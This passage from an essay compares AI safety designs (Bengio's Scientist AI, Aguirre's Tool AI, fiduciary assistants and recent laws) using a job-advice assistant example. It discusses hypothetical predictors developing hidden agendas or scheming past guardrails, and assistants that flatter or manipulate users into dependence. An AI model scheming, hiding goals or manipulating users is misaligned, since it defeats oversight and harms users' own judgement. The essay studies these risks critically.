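A forecast of either 0.9 or 0.1 would be accurate once the person sees it. A forecast of 0.7 would be inaccurate, because showing it would raise the true probability to 0.9. A rule against lying therefore allows the system to show either 0.9 or 0.1, even though the choice changes the person's probability of moving by 80 percentage points.

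The team leave this choice to the scaffold, which must use an explicit, audited criterion. They suggest, for example, preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of the harmful event H. The result then depends on what counts as harm, as these invented figures show.

| Harmful event | Risk if the person moves | Risk if they stay | Risk after a forecast of 0.9 | Risk after a forecast of 0.1 | Forecast shown |
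|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression within a year | 2% | 5% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 0.9 |
| Separation from the partner | 20% | 5% | 18.5% | 6.5% | 0.1 |

Whoever defines H therefore has a large influence on whether this person moves. In the team's design, that is the designer, who has never met the person or the partner. An audit would show which harm the designer chose, but not whether this user would have chosen the same one. If H covered only catastrophes, the two forecasts might tie, and the scaffold would then need a criterion other than accuracy to choose between them, because both are accurate.

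The guardrail doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the person would take the job with probability 0.4 without seeing a forecast, which makes the risk of separation 11%. A forecast of 0.9 would raise the log-odds of separation by about 0.6. If the threshold is an increase of 0.5, the system would withhold that forecast but could still show 0.1, so the guardrail would block only the forecast that encourages the person to go.

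Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. Here that question has only one answer, 0.4, so the predictor can't steer the person by choosing between answers. But if the system then shows the person 0.4, they will take the job with probability 0.1, so the forecast is accurate only if they never read it.

Some people react against forecasts. If this person took the job with probability 0.1 after seeing a forecast of at least 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, no forecast would be consistent. The team would let the scaffold pick the forecast with roughly the smallest mismatch. Here that forecast is 0.5, which would still be wrong by 0.4.

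For personal decisions, the best response may be to withhold the numerical forecast, which the design allows. The system could explain that the forecast depends mostly on how the person reacts to it, then help with questions whose answers don't depend on that reaction, such as what the rent would be. This answer would be less impressive, but it would leave the decision with the person, as Karnofsky wanted.

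### Usefulness without agency, and hidden goals

A common objection is that a system without goals would be too passive to compete, because useful AI has to search for information, run experiments and adapt. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do the searching. A component that learns which lookups to make should be judged only by whether those lookups improve the predictions. For science, the team propose that the system suggest the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and that people carry them out.

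This is a good answer for research and for factual questions about a job offer. But economic pressure to build agents would remain, and the team concede that a system combining their predictor with an agentic model may itself be an agent. Companies would also have to give up training on users' reactions, which helps make assistants likeable.

Another worry is that a predictor might acquire a goal of its own. Like the news recommender in Krueger and colleagues' example, it might score better by making the world easier to predict. Miehling and colleagues describe a neuroscience theory that the brain can reduce its prediction errors either by revising its model of the world or by acting to make its predictions come true. A personal assistant could similarly reduce its errors by encouraging its user to stick to routines.

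The main reply is that the predictor trains on a fixed set of data that developers have already collected, so nothing it does to the world can improve its score on that data. Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe, and their design gives longer theories a lower initial probability. Ten extra bits of description reduce that probability by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten.

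The argument about fixed data is stronger than the one about length. The ideal reasoner gives less weight to longer theories, but the actual predictor is a neural network that only approximates that reasoner. Bengio and colleagues argue that scheming would use computing power the network needs for accurate predictions, which puts a hidden agenda at a disadvantage but does not rule it out. They also require explanations in ordinary language and have the predictor check the steps, so a hidden agenda should either show up in the explanations or cause errors. They accept that this only partly solves the problem of finding out what a network has learned but cannot put into words.

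Critics also doubt that Scientist AI would be useful as a guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that Scientist AI could not reliably filter harmful prompts for a more powerful system, and that if it were equally capable, people would have little reason to use the untrusted system. Bengio and colleagues do require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the predictor as one component that developers should combine with independent verification and other controls. For an emotionally adaptive assistant, those controls would have to include studies of its users, because a predictor's estimate of harm does not show whether people were harmed.

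### Aguirre's Tool AI

Bengio and colleagues focus on whether a system has goals, while Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, focuses on how far it combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent anyone from building AI that has all three at or above the level of top human experts, partly by capping the computing power that developers may use.

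*Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human companion website, describes the systems that would remain. The least worrying are strong in only one respect, such as an auction-bidding program that acts by itself, a small language model that can discuss almost anything, or AlphaGo, which is brilliant at one game. Systems that are strong in two respects are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger, and doesn't claim that tools are harmless.

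This category is broader than Karnofsky's because it includes competent agents with a narrow and controllable task. Aguirre thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works surprisingly well for current models, though people can get around it with modest effort. In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues instead consider this training a source of unwanted goals.

All three versions of the job-advice assistant would qualify as Tool AI if they remained under human control. They are general and fairly intelligent, but they can't act on their own. Adaptation to the user isn't one of the three properties, so a company could add memory and training on ratings without moving the assistant closer to the forbidden overlap.

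Meaningful human control is therefore an important condition, and Aguirre says it has two parts. People must be closely involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system does act autonomously, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of some event, together with a reason to believe that probability is correct. In the best case, developers could prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as a working off-switch.

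Version C can formally meet both parts. The person with the job offer reads the advice, makes every decision and can close the program at any time, but months of encouragement may still have changed what seems reasonable to them. An assistant that shapes its user's judgement can leave the user in control of the assistant but not of their own decision. These two kinds of control are easy to confuse because they usually go together.

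Aguirre calls personalised persuasion, attention capture and manipulation a significant threat from the systems he would permit. He expects companies to generate addictive content for a single person and improve it using that person's responses. He says that society's failure to control social media "does not bode well". Overall, he thinks permitted systems are probably manageable if people cooperate, at least while those systems remain about as powerful as the best ones of early 2025.

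His standard for guarantees, which requires a number and a reason to believe it, could help here. Developers of a personal assistant could report how much more likely long-term users are than new ones to follow bad advice. Even an off-switch that works every time is a poor guarantee if users gradually lose the ability to tell when to press it. Trials could estimate the difference between long-term and new users, but mathematical proof is unlikely to help because the difference depends on people as well as code.

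### Assistants with a duty of loyalty

Aguirre's remedy for manipulation is an assistant with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put someone else's interests first. He had worked on this idea before he proposed Tool AI. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) pointed out that people generally assume their doctors, lawyers and financial advisers are acting in their best interests, and asked what people should assume about assistants such as Alexa and Siri. In *AI Loyalty by Design*, Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues (2021) argued that where people need high loyalty, designers should build systems primarily to benefit their users from the start. They argued that, at a minimum, the systems should be open about conflicts of interest that designers can't avoid.

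Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, makes a similar proposal for AI agents. It would classify both the company that trains a model and the company that offers it to users as fiduciaries, especially in high-stakes settings. Within the tasks users delegate, these companies would have to act in users' best interests, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. This avoids Margaryan's worry about transferring responsibility to machines, because the duty falls on companies, which courts can hold to account.

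A duty of loyalty would cover some cases that Aguirre's three properties do not. A company that trained version C to discourage people from cancelling their subscriptions would be serving itself at its users' expense, however little autonomy the assistant had.

But a loyal assistant can hardly serve its user's interests without representing what that user needs and values. Benthall and Shekman (2023) say in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that the designer of a fiduciary system should understand its context, identify whom it serves and assess their best interests. This remedy for manipulation may therefore require a richer user model, which would also make manipulation easier. Karnofsky's fixed display procedure and Scientist AI's memoryless predictor limit adaptation for safety, whereas a loyal assistant may need a good deal of it.

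"Loyal" is also ambiguous. Aguirre uses it in one passage for an AI that obeys its user and elsewhere for one that puts the user's interests first. These conflict when a person wants something that is bad for them. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold because the patient insists is obedient but not a good fiduciary. Training on users' ratings encourages obedience, but putting users' interests first may require an assistant to tell them what they don't want to hear and accept a low rating.

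Even a company with no interests of its own would have to decide which of the user's interests count, and Carroll and colleagues' comparison of eight objectives suggests that no simple rule will settle this when the user's wants change. Benthall and Shekman's second step, identifying whom the system serves, raises the question of whether the assistant also serves the partner, who has a stake in the move but may never have used it. A lawyer for one spouse owes the other very little, whereas a family doctor may have duties to both.

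Loyalty is also hard to verify. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a Stanford workshop, asks whether anyone can test if a system's decisions are free from the influence of third parties or its provider's business model. Participants suggested independent audits and simulations in isolated test environments. Such tests could show whether an assistant recommends its owner's products over better ones. Testing whether the assistant had flattered a user into dependence would be harder, because the simulated user would have to change over time as a real one does.

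A duty of loyalty has fairly clear implications for the self-fulfilling forecast. A human adviser who knew their prediction would decide the matter and privately chose which one to give would be abusing the client's trust. A loyal assistant should disclose that its forecast would influence the decision and ask the person which outcomes they most want to avoid. The user would then supply the values the scaffold needs in order to choose.

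### Laws that look at the effect on users

Legislators have begun to regulate AI systems without distinguishing tools from agents. The European Union's AI Act, whose first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The ban can cover a system that only writes text, but it applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

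The same law bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. An assistant that infers an employee's mood from typed messages therefore falls outside the ban, even though the resulting user model could be just as useful for steering that person.

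New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, includes adaptation through memory in its definition. It covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations and preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, similarly covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Among other things, it requires measures to keep chatbots from encouraging suicide and break reminders for users known to be minors.

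These definitions identify version B more directly than Aguirre's three properties do, though a general assistant might fall outside them if a court decided that it didn't simulate a relationship. The reminders do little to protect users' judgement, because knowing that advice came from an AI didn't make participants in Cheng and colleagues' study resist it. The rules on suicide address a much more serious harm, but a company can follow them and still train its assistant to win approval in the same way.

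The European ban comes closest to regulating influence itself, but it would be difficult to apply to version C. It is unclear whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if it came from training on ratings and nobody at the company intended it. A court would also need evidence that the person with the job offer would have decided differently without the assistant. The company might be able to show how a different version affected thousands of other users, but nobody can observe what this person would have decided without the assistant.
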